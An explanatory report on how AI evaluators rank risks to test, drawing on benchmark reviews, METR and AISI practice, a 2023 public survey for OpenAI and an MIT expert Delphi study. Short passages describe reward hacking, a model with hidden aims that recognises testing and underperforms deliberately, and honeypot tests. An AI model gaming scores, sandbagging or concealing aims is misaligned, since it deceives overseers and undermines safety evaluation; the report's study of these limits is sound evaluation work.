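# Combining expert and public input to decide which AI capabilities and risks to evaluate first

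## Why evaluators need a priority list

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what it causes when people use it. AI developers, government institutes and independent research organisations run evaluations, and the results inform decisions about releases, safeguards and regulation. AI could cause many more kinds of harm than evaluators have the staff, money or model access to test for. Every evaluator therefore works from a priority list, written or unwritten, that ranks what to test first or sorts it into tiers. Drawing up this list takes technical knowledge, which specialists have, and judgements about which harms matter most, on which the wider public has a claim to be heard.

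### Capabilities and risk areas

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) write that an evaluator usually first selects a target, such as a particular risk of harm, then turns it into something observable, measures it, and judges the result against a standard such as "safe enough". In their view, choosing the target is a value judgement in any evaluation, as is choosing the measure and the standard.

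An evaluation may target a capability or a risk area. A capability is something an AI system can do, such as finding flaws in software. A risk area is a class of harm that AI could cause or make worse, such as cyberattacks. A capability does not necessarily lead to harm. According to The Decoder's May 2026 article *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, the browser maker Mozilla used an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find vulnerabilities in Firefox, and fixed a record 423 security issues that April. The same skill leads to a cyberattack only if someone wants to attack, gets past the model's safeguards, turns a flaw into a working exploit and reaches an unpatched machine.

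A capability score does not by itself measure risk. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes this view in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025. AISI staff map "pathways to harm", for example from a coding skill to an attack on critical infrastructure, and hold that test results cannot become risk assessments without such a map.

Some harms depend mainly on the people who use the system. Overreliance, for example, means trusting an AI system more than its accuracy warrants, so evaluators have to observe users to detect it. Weidinger and colleagues distinguish tests of the system itself, studies of people interacting with it, and studies of its effects on society. For misinformation, these would measure how often the system produces false statements, whether readers believe them, and whether trust in shared media declines.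 If an entry on the priority list is only "misinformation", evaluators still have to decide which of these studies to fund.

### Evaluation capacity is scarce and wears out

More reliable tests take longer, so a team that wants more trustworthy results can test fewer risk areas. AISI sorts its tests into tiers by effort. Automated tests cover many areas with low accuracy and take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Tests that need substantial manual work take one to two weeks. The most thorough tier can take several weeks. It includes full red teaming, in which specialists try to get harmful help from a model, and can include uplift studies, which compare people using the AI system with people using existing tools such as internet search. AISI considers it impractical to run uplift studies for every domain of concern.

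METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows how much work one evaluation takes. METR is a research organisation that measures how long a task an AI system can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. The roughly 1,000 runs for one model should take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks, tasks need repair, and several people must check suspicious runs for "reward hacks", in which a system obtains the score without doing the work. METR says it skips some releases for lack of capacity, and it has listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a measurement.

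Tests also become less useful as models improve. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and increased the number of tasks that take a human eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. In March it evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated that the model would succeed half the time on tasks of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. On 8 May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder, so one more success or failure can change the estimate considerably. METR could still use the set to show that a later model was much stronger, but not to measure how much stronger.

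Replacing worn-out tests is expensive. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work so that it can measure how long humans take. Each successful attempt at a 16-hour task takes a specialist two full working days, before any AI system has tried it. An evaluator that budgets only for running existing tests will be unable to measure the newest models, and the METR case suggests that this can happen within months.

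### What testing without a list leaves out

Weidinger and colleagues collected every safety evaluation of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. Three quarters of them tested text output, four tested audio, and none tested video. Coverage was thin even for well-studied harms. The collection held 83 evaluations of representation harms, which arise when a system stereotypes or misrepresents a group, but 60 of these looked at text alone, and 17% covered bias about binary gender and occupation. Age, religion and disability received little attention. The collection shows that the field had tested what was familiar and easy to score, although Weidinger and colleagues did not claim to have found everything, and it does not include later evaluations.

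*Bench-2-CoP*, a later study by Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), compared existing tests with a list that regulators had written. The list is in the Code of Practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act, and it names capabilities and tendencies that developers of the most capable models should examine. The study used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule) into those categories, and one question could count in several. Human experts had first labelled 597 questions as a check. The model's agreement with them was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

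| Category in the Code of Practice | Questions found by Prandi and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
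| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research and development | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
| Conflict or mis-coordination with other AI systems | 0 |

The high count for hallucination comes mostly from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, because the study treats a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. The six benchmarks exclude coding tests and SecureBio, a biosecurity test that both OpenAI and Anthropic report using, according to the study's own survey. The count also leaves out confidential tests by outside evaluators. A zero therefore means that six public benchmarks contain no such question, and somebody may well be testing for the capability elsewhere. The number of questions is also a crude measure of effort, since one long cyber exercise can reveal more about a model than a hundred quiz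 items. The study does support the narrower conclusion that the benchmarks developers most often cite in public give almost no evidence about several of the gravest items on the EU's list.

The imbalance extends beyond those six. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 test only for risks that researchers had already defined and verified. Another 33 test for new instances of broadly understood risks, and only two test for behaviour that nobody had foreseen. Only 72 of the 210 state which risks they leave out, so readers usually cannot tell what a benchmark with a good score missed.

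*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that take actions with software tools, and finds that most risk categories now have dedicated benchmarks. Nine address safety among several interacting agents, which none of the six benchmarks reviewed by Prandi and colleagues covered. But a category can have benchmarks and still have large gaps. All nine run in closed test environments with restricted tools, and no benchmark checks whether an agent loses its safety instructions when it summarizes a long record of its work, which agents do routinely.

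Commercial interest partly explains which social impacts developers report on. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources. Only 8.06% of the developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. Reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although earlier reports had shown that it could be done. One employee of a developer told the researchers that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". This comment comes from only one of ten interviews, but it is consistent with what developers report. Without an agreed public list of priorities, developers' own priorities guide what is evaluated first.

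### Completeness, plausibility and feasibility

Anyone checking a priority list can ask whether it is complete, whether each risk on it is plausible, and whether testing for each risk is feasible. Each question requires different evidence, and a good answer to one does not make up for a bad answer to another.

A list is complete if it covers every important risk area, but nobody can prove that it does. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluators test only for dangers they have thought of, while AI systems learn from material so unlike a human education that they may acquire skills nobody anticipated. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not even systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A practical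 sign of completeness is that new contributors whose backgrounds differ from those of the original contributors stop adding entries.

A risk is plausible if a credible path leads from an AI system to the harm, but a plausible risk can still be improbable. If a harm requires four steps, and each has a one-in-ten chance of happening given the ones before it, every step is credible and so the risk is plausible, yet the whole path has a probability of one in 10,000. Such a risk may still deserve a high place on the list if the harm would be large enough. A risk should come off the list if a required step is physically impossible, however frightening the risk sounds.

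An evaluation is feasible if evaluators can build and run a valid test within a few years, with staff, access and money they can obtain. A valid test measures what it is meant to measure, and this requirement is the difficult one for some of the most serious risks, such as an AI system that has acquired aims nobody intended and hides them. The EU's Code covers this risk by listing "misalignment with human intent". The path to harm is also credible, because the system could recognise that it is being tested, deliberately perform badly, and use its full abilities after release.

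Evaluators lack a test that can show a system is safe. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, consider "honeypots", staged situations in which a system could do harm apparently unobserved. Misbehaviour in a honeypot is informative, but a system that behaves well may be safe or may have recognised the staging. Further training on human demonstrations could force a system to reveal some skills, but no demonstrations exist for skills that no human has. Barnett and Thiergart regard these limits as fundamental to any method that judges systems by observed behaviour. That claim may be too strong, but it is still reasonable to accept that a test that finds no problem proves little today.

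A risk that cannot yet feasibly be evaluated should stay on the list, and evaluators should fund research into a test and rely on other safeguards in the meantime. The right remedy also depends on why evaluation isn't feasible. Reuel and colleagues found that the labour conditions of data workers go largely unexamined partly because methods are poor and partly because only developers hold the records. A regulator with the power to demand those records could remove the second obstacle, but that power would not produce a valid test for hidden aims.

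### What the public can tell an evaluator, and what experts add

Different forms of public input help with different parts of the problem. An open consultation is a call for comments that anyone may answer. It mainly helps evaluators avoid omissions, because people who have lived with a harm can describe something that no panel had considered. Yu and colleagues recommend involving outsiders in test design to bring up harms that would otherwise go unnoticed. The drawback is that respondents select themselves, so the replies do not show what share of the population agrees. If 400 of 500 replies name the same risk, the evaluator knows only that 400 people or organisations cared enough to write, perhaps because a campaign group supplied the text.

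Surveying a representative sample can show an evaluator how widely people share a concern. The organisers choose participants to match a population on traits such as age, sex, income and region. With 1,000 people drawn at random, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. However, such a sample is likely to miss people with rare knowledge. If one adult in 10,000 has worked as a content moderator, a sample of 1,000 has roughly a one in ten chance of including one. Participants also answer quickly, and many have hardly thought about the systems they are asked about. A pairwise survey, in which people repeatedly choose between two statements, makes ranking easier but does not give participants the knowledge they lack.

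In deliberation, participants receive information, hear one another's reasons and may change their minds. This suits trade-offs, such as whether to spend a fixed sum on testing for a rare catastrophe or for a small harm that affects millions. A deliberating group is usually too small to estimate national opinion from its vote, and whoever writes the briefing papers can bias the outcome. Evaluators will often learn more from the participants' recorded reasons than from the vote count.

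Experts are better placed than the public to judge whether a path to harm is plausible and what a valid test would require. Some of this work cannot be done in public because, as AISI notes, detailed accounts of attack paths are often highly sensitive. Organisers can collect expert judgements in a Delphi study, an anonymous survey in several rounds, which reduces the influence of well-known participants. Experts have less authority on how bad one harm is compared with another. Most benchmarks do not address that question. Of the 210 reviewed by Yu and colleagues, only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled justification for the levels.

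### Ways of combining the two

Organisers can consult the public and the experts one after the other, side by side, or in the same room.

If experts and the public contribute one after the other, the order matters. If an open consultation produces the first list and experts then remove whatever they cannot test, harms that people care about may be dropped for purely technical reasons, and the people who raised them will want to know why. If the experts write the list and the public only ranks it, the public cannot add anything the experts left out. A second round, in which the first group sees what the other has changed, reduces both problems but takes more time.

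Experts and the public can rank the same list of risks without seeing each other's answers. This keeps their disagreements visible unless someone averages the rankings. Suppose experts rank cyberattacks first and overreliance eighth, while a public sample does the reverse. Both risks would have an average rank of 4.5, so a risk that both groups ranked fourth would finish above them, even though neither group thinks it the most urgent. It seems better to publish both rankings and state in advance how to handle conflicts, for instance by reserving part of the budget for each group's first choice.

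When specialists and members of the public meet in person, a specialist can explain why a proposed test would not work, and a member of the public can ask why a common harm is ranked so low. The exchange may change minds on both sides. It also favours confident speakers and people with titles, and organisers cannot tell from a single agreed ranking whether the others were persuaded or just gave way. They can find out by holding private votes before and after the discussion.

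## Asking the public: the 2023 survey for OpenAI

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a US nonprofit, asked 1,000 Americans what would make AI safe for the public. It wanted to find risks for which researchers could then build evaluations. It published the results that October in *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). OpenAI had agreed to be a "committed audience", which meant it would join a discussion with some of the participants and respond to the findings, but did not have to act on them.

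The organisers focused the survey on evaluations for three reasons. First, an evaluation is specific enough for someone to act on. Second, separate worries, such as manipulation and bias, can each have their own evaluation. Third, policymakers knew too little about how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, behave. The second reason is weaker than it looks because evaluations compete for the same staff and money.

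### How the survey worked

The organisers recruited a sample that matched US census figures on age, gender, income and region. They told participants beforehand that the process would inform decisions at leading AI labs. Over two weeks, participants voted on All Our Ideas, a website for pairwise surveys. They were given an unfinished sentence about AI safety, ending in "I want to make sure", and chose which of two statements completed it better.

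The first participants needed something to vote on, so the organisers wrote 92 "seed statements". These covered what the harm is, whom it affects, how to measure and reduce it, who should do that work, and whether the public should see the results. One was that a language model should not pretend to be human.

Participants could submit their own statements, which the organisers moderated by criteria set in advance. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant remarks, and statements "that we could not action on", and rewrote some confusing ones. They added 44 of the participants' statements to the pool, bringing the total to 136.

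Salganik and Levy (2012) explain in *Wiki surveys* that they built All Our Ideas to accept new entries because respondents to an ordinary survey tend to keep to the answers on offer, so researchers don't find out what they forgot to include. In an older experiment on what people value in a job, virtually everyone given a list of five answers chose one of them, but nearly 60% of those asked without the list gave an answer that was not on it. An "other" box would collect some of these answers, but later respondents could not vote on them.

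### How votes become scores

Each vote gives one statement a win and the other a loss. Salganik and Levy give the formula that the website used to turn these into a score between 0 and 100:

score = 100 × (wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2)

Suppose four participants each compare a statement on overreliance with a different statement, and three prefer the one on overreliance. That statement has three wins and one loss, so its score is 100 × 4/6, or 67.

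| Record | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No votes yet | 100 × 1/2 | 50 |
| 3 wins, 1 loss | 100 × 4/6 | 67 |
| 67 wins, 33 losses | 100 × 68/102 | 67 |
| 20 wins, 80 losses | 100 × 21/102 | 21 |

The added 1 and 2 keep a new statement from jumping to 100 after a single win, but a score based on four votes is still unreliable. One more win would raise the statement with three wins to 71, while the one with 67 wins would stay at 67. The Collective Intelligence Project says only that its "priority score" is based on the ratio of wins to losses, so the 2023 site may have used a slightly different formula.

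A score of 67 means that a statement would win about two of every three votes against other statements in the pool, not that 67% of Americans agree with it. Because every vote has a winner and a loser, scores average about 50 even if people care deeply about every statement. A low score therefore shows that people thought other things mattered more, though they may still have thought the statement important.

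Pairwise voting is useful for setting priorities because participants cannot call everything urgent or choose which pairs they see. With 136 statements and random pairing, someone who wanted to promote a particular statement would see it about once in 68 votes.

The simple formula also has two weaknesses, which Salganik and Levy acknowledge. It gives the same credit for beating a popular statement as for beating an unpopular one, and it counts votes instead of people, so someone who votes 100 times has 100 times the influence of someone who votes once. They developed a statistical model that corrects both problems but takes hours to run. In two earlier surveys, its scores correlated at about 0.95 with those from the simple formula, so using the simple formula made little difference there. Counting votes instead of people is more of a concern in the 2023 survey, because the organisers had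 taken care to recruit a sample that matched the census, and the votes might not match it if some groups voted more often than others.

Small differences between scores probably mean little. The Collective Intelligence Project printed its top scores without vote counts or margins of error, but an earlier survey on the same platform, All Our Ideas, allows a rough estimate. New York City's government ran that survey for its sustainability plan and received 31,893 responses from 1,436 people, about 22 each. At that rate, 1,000 participants would cast 22,000 votes, and each of the 136 statements would appear in roughly 320 of them. A score near 65 would then have a margin of error of about five points either way, even if every vote came from a different person. The five highest scores in 2023 lie between 63 and 67, so chance could easily explain their order.

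### What participants ranked highest

The table paraphrases the statements with the highest and lowest scores.

| Position | Participants were asked to "make sure" that | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest five | People fully understand AI systems and do not rely too much on something they don't understand | 67 |
| | There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
| | Systems can check facts, detect hate speech and violence, and refuse harmful questions | 64 |
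| | People use AI to help others and not to hurt them | 64 |
| | Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and its developers are open about how it works | 63 |
| Lowest five | People do not become too attached to chatbots as friends or romantic partners | 37 |
| | The model "does just repeat" what its user will agree with | 37 |
| | The law treats AI models as dangerous, like nuclear weapons | 35 |
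| | AI systems may speak as freely as people do | 33 |
| | Regulations and disclaimers disappear and AI can "run wild" | 20 |

The organisers conclude that people want regulation, and the 46-point gap between the second statement and the last supports this conclusion. The low score for treating AI like nuclear weapons suggests that people do not support every strict measure. The statement about repeating what users want to hear is harder to interpret because it seems to be missing a "not". If participants saw it in that form, they may have voted against it because they dislike flattery from chatbots.

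After the vote, the organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories and averaged the scores in each. The top three were oversight, understanding and governance, which all concern how society handles risks. Misuse came fourth and was the highest-ranked category of risk. The rest, in order, were performance and truthfulness, advanced AI (for example, systems that take over), the structure of the AI industry, diversity and inclusion, social and economic effects, legality, ethics and behaviour, cognitive impact, wellbeing, access, and fear of heavy-handed governance. The category sizes add up to 166 for 136 statements, so some statements evidently belong to more than one category.

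The Collective Intelligence Project infers that people are more concerned about good governance than about any specific risk. But the survey mixed remedies with the harms they are meant to prevent. A person who chooses "enough regulation" over "no misinformation" may want regulation because of misinformation. Broad statements may also have an advantage in this format. When the OECD ran an All Our Ideas survey on education, its staff told Salganik and Levy that the top priorities read like "constitutional language". One high-scoring idea was "Teach to think, not to regurgitate". Separate surveys on harms and remedies would have given evaluators a clearer answer.

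Even if the governance result is correct, an evaluator cannot use it to decide which model to test or what to test for. The organisers acknowledge that the top concerns went beyond evaluations, and that oversight and governance require reviewing company policies more than testing models. A regulator could use that finding, but a team with a fixed testing budget would have to start with misuse, the fourth category.

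The 19 statements about misuse cover scams, hacking, surveillance, weapons, censorship and false information, which need quite different tests. A statement about spreading misinformation ranked 8th of 136, while one about disinformation, which is false information spread on purpose, ranked 35th. The two worries overlap heavily, so the gap probably reflects wording or chance as much as any difference in concern.

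The ranking of overreliance also depends on whether one looks at statements or categories. The most popular statement combines a call for understanding with a warning against overreliance, so a vote for it does not show which half persuaded the voter. The organisers list tests for overreliance under "cognitive impact", a category that has only three statements and ranked twelfth, near the bottom. The survey is a reason to study overreliance, but it does not establish that the public wants it evaluated first.

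### Whether the organisers' list was complete

Participants wrote about a third of the statements in the 2023 survey and the organisers wrote the rest as seeds, but the top five all came from participants. If authorship made no difference to a statement's success, this would happen in about one of every 330 surveys. The earlier cases are less striking. In New York, for example, participants wrote eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas, but they had also written 244 of the 269 ideas in the pool.

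A participant's idea may do well in the vote even if the organisers already knew of the risk it describes. Salganik and Levy interviewed people who ran such surveys and found that participants' ideas do well for two reasons. Some contain new information. New Yorkers proposed plugging ships into the electricity grid so that they would not run their engines in port, which linked freight and energy policy in a way that staff might not have prioritised. Other ideas express a familiar aim in new words. City officials spoke of protecting the watershed, and the most popular idea came from a resident who asked them to ban fracking (drilling for oil or gas by fracturing rock) there.

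Most of the top five statements from 2023 seem to be familiar aims in new words. Regulation, transparency and the prevention of harm fit easily under the organisers' original headings. Overreliance is the best candidate for a real omission from the seed statements, but OpenAI notes that it had already discussed that risk in the system card published with GPT-4. The Citizens Foundation, which runs All Our Ideas, claims in *AI Risk Prioritization* that the public "expanded" an expert agenda. The public did expand the list of statements. Finding out whether it also expanded the list of risk areas would require comparing each new statement, however popular, with the risks already listed.

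### Where the design fell short

The statements that the organisers removed included one that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". OpenAI could hardly have turned this into an evaluation, but removing it meant nobody could learn how much support it had. The opposite extreme, letting AI "run wild", stayed in the pool and came last, so the survey could show that participants rejected an absence of rules, but not whether they would also have rejected a ban. It would have been better to put the removed statement to the vote and mark it as a matter for legislators.

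It is also not entirely clear who voted. The method section describes a recruited, representative sample, but OpenAI says in its response that it took part by "sending the poll to a subset of ChatGPT users". The report does not reconcile the two accounts. If those users' votes counted towards the ranking, it would lean towards the views of people who already use chatbots, and it would be wrong to present it as the view of the US public.

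Six participants then met OpenAI at a roundtable. The organisers had contacted the first few people who expressed interest and spoken briefly with them to check that they were serious and available. One of the six compared ChatGPT to satellite navigation, which had weakened people's habit of memorising routes, and feared a similar loss of independent thinking. "I see myself falling into that same trap," she said. Another worried that governments and individuals would hand over decisions until people lost control of their lives.

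The organisers used such remarks to define overreliance in a way that evaluators can use. The definition covers people who take less part in decisions, accept a model's answers uncritically, or neglect other sources. The organisers also suggested comparing how often users believe a false claim from a language model and the same claim from a person, and following users for longer to see whether their skills decline. The small group therefore contributed more to test design than the ranking did.

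The roundtable also showed that people had little information when they voted. One participant learned there that chatbots generally do not update from conversations with users, so he could not teach them traits directly. He wished he could have found this out earlier. The survey gave participants statements to compare, without a briefing on how the systems work or what evidence exists for each harm. It did not ask whether each harm was plausible or whether anyone could build a valid test for it, so its scores measure only importance.

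### What OpenAI did with the results

OpenAI's written response takes up less than a page at the end of the report. OpenAI agrees that overreliance needs "more thorough evaluation", and mentions its work on AI literacy, its grants to ten teams for experiments with public input, and its network of outside red teamers. It does not name an evaluation that it will build because of the survey, or set a date or budget for one. On a web page about the Collective Intelligence Project's wider programme, *Alignment Assemblies*, the organisers write that the outcomes "will be used to inform model evaluations and release criteria", but this is a promise and does not show that OpenAI changed any test.

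The closest later evaluation tests for emotional reliance. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it would add this risk to its standard safety tests for future models. The company looks for signs that someone is becoming attached to the model at the expense of relationships, obligations or wellbeing. According to an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, the test checks whether a model produces content that violates OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence. OpenAI's automated grading found that an updated GPT-5 behaved as desired 97% of the time on more than 1,000 difficult conversations, compared with 50% for the previous version.

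This evaluation covers only a small part of what participants described. It examines the model's replies, but participants were also concerned about effects on users, such as whether they believe wrong answers or lose the habit of thinking for themselves. OpenAI credits more than 170 clinicians with supporting the work and does not mention the 2023 survey, in which attachment to chatbots was among the five lowest-scoring statements. The ranking therefore probably did not lead to the test, although the survey may have kept OpenAI aware of reliance as a general subject.

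The low score for attachment also shows that a public ranking can become outdated quickly. By October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. At OpenAI's event *Democratizing AI* (2025), Nabiha Syed of the Mozilla Foundation described an international survey by the Collective Intelligence Project. A little over half of the participants were very worried about intimate connections with AI, and about half already used it for emotional support. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so they do not measure a change in opinion, but they suggest that an evaluator should repeat the consultation as people gain experience with the technology.

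### Public input after 2023

The link between public input and a decision is clearer in OpenAI's later work, although that decision concerned how models should behave, not which risks to evaluate first. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranking four possible replies to each prompt and explaining their choices. OpenAI compared these rankings with those of an AI model instructed to apply its Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. The two agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

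OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposals and reviewed them internally. It adopted some changes, deferred others, and set aside others for reasons of principle or feasibility. The public's influence is documented, at least by OpenAI's own account, which links participants' answers to changes in the Model Spec. The company also released the data so that others could examine them. The public's power was still limited, because OpenAI chose the prompts, made the final decisions, and did not ask participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant. The 80% figure also needs some caution, because the AI model's earlier training had included data on human preferences, which may have brought it closer to participants' views than the text of the Model Spec alone would.

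The Collective Intelligence Project has moved from asking people to rank risks towards involving them in building tests. *Democracy and AI*, its review of 2025, describes Weval, a platform on which people without technical training can create evaluations. For a test of political bias, about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives helped produce 400 prompts and 107 criteria, and over 70% across the political groups agreed on what counts as bias. In India, the organisation worked with Microsoft Research and Karya, which pays workers to generate and assess data, to collect more than 25,000 queries in 11 languages and over 100,000 manual assessments of AI systems' answers. In these projects the public helps decide what a good answer looks like, whereas evaluators make that decision when the public only ranks risks.

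It is uncertain how much these evaluations have affected AI developers. The Collective Intelligence Project says that they "influenced model tuning, safety decisions, and release planning" in 2025, and that Meta, Cohere and the British and American AI safety institutes used its international surveys to shape evaluation agendas. The review does not identify a model that a developer altered or a test that an institute moved up its list, so outsiders cannot check these claims. For 2026, the organisation planned tests of whether AI systems are truthful and impartial. Experts would define the technical constraints, and members of the public would deliberate on the criteria.

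## Asking experts: the MIT study of 24 AI risks

In the 2023 survey for OpenAI, members of the public chose which concerns mattered more to them, but were not asked how likely or how serious each harm was. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) put those questions to 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025, asking how much harm each of 24 AI risks would cause over the next five years. The core team works at MIT's FutureTech research group and the University of Queensland in Australia. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if current practices continue. That result depends heavily on who answered and on what counts as a catastrophe.

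### How a Delphi study works

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, which researchers have applied since at least 1963. It suits questions on which experts have informed opinions but little data. A Delphi study usually runs as follows:

1. The organisers choose a panel and send every member the same questions.
2. Each expert answers alone, giving a rating and, ideally, a reason for it.
3. The organisers remove the names and show the panel how the ratings are spread and what reasons people gave.
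4. Each expert reconsiders, and either changes the rating or keeps it.
5. The organisers repeat the last two steps for a fixed number of rounds, or until the answers settle.

Because the answers are anonymous, an expert can contradict a famous colleague without knowing it, and can change position without embarrassment. The written reasons also help experts notice and correct misunderstandings, such as when two ratings differ because one expert counted deaths and the other counted money. But some people move towards the middle only because they notice they are outliers, so agreement in the last round does not prove that anyone was persuaded.

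The MIT study ran its three rounds in September, October and November 2025. As feedback, the experts received bar charts of the panel's ratings, the experts' comments without names, and summaries of those comments, some of them AI-generated. In later rounds, the survey form already contained each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but also made it easiest to leave them unchanged. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

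Some experts changed their minds. One gave regulators and other governance bodies a higher responsibility rating for AI systems that work worse for some groups, after concluding that only these bodies could set binding standards. Another expert kept these bodies' rating for fraud low, arguing that judges are not responsible for the crimes that come before them.

### The panel's list of risks

The experts rated a list of risks from the AI Risk Repository, a database that combines 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. It sorts them into seven domains and 24 narrower categories. Peter Slattery, who is on the study's core team, led the work on the repository.

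| Domain | Risks that the experts rated |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities in AI systems |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of consensus reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams |
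| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralization; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

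Merging many lists makes an omission less likely, but a risk absent from all the earlier lists would be absent from the merged one too. The panel rated the categories it was given, so the study provides little evidence about whether the list is complete.

Experts rated severity only for risks on which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters varies widely. For example, 163 people claimed expertise in lack of transparency and 120 in dangerous capabilities, but only 34 in environmental harm.

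### How the severity score works

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they are doing and add no safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The question, as worded in MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, asks how likely each level of harm is "to occur from" the risk.

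The scale describes each level for ten areas of harm. The table shows four of them.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities | At most a contained breach of basic data |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
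| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting over 1 million people, or widespread surveillance |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse | Total surveillance state |

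The other six areas are infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, and human and civil rights.

The severity score is a weighted mean, as MIT FutureTech's *Severity & Concern* describes it. If p₁ to p₅ are the shares of the 100 points that an expert gives to the five levels, then

severity = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄ + 5 × p₅

One expert on discrimination explained that biased systems for hiring, credit and health care were spreading without adequate safeguards. Under business as usual, this expert gave 70 points to "substantial" and 30 to "severe", for a score of 3 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.3 = 3.3. With mitigations, the expert gave 60 points to "substantial" and 20 to "severe" but did not account for the other 20. If those points went to "minor", the score would be 3.0. The panel's score for a risk is the average of the experts' individual scores.

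The formula treats every step on the scale as equally large, although the steps differ in deaths and dollars. Suppose one expert is certain that a risk will cause substantial harm, which means at most 99 casualties. Another sees an even chance of negligible harm or a catastrophe with over a million deaths. Both answers score 3.0. An evaluator who wants to prevent mass deaths should therefore look at the points that experts gave to "catastrophic" before the average.

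### What the experts rated most severe

These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
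| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

For dangerous capabilities, the 21.5 points on "catastrophic" contribute about 1.08 (5 × 0.215) to the score of 3.49. The other 78.5 points contribute 2.41, so they average just over level 3. The panel therefore expected substantial harm, with about a one in five chance of catastrophe. False information has nearly the same score despite a much smaller chance of catastrophe, because experts placed more of their other points on "severe".

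Saeri and colleagues calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new panels at random from the same experts and recalculating the result each time. The intervals show how much the average might change with a different panel recruited in the same way, but not whether experts of this kind are right. Since all five overlap, the study does not establish the order of these risks. The interval for false information also extends below 10%, so the count of 18 risks above 10% could easily have been a little higher or lower.

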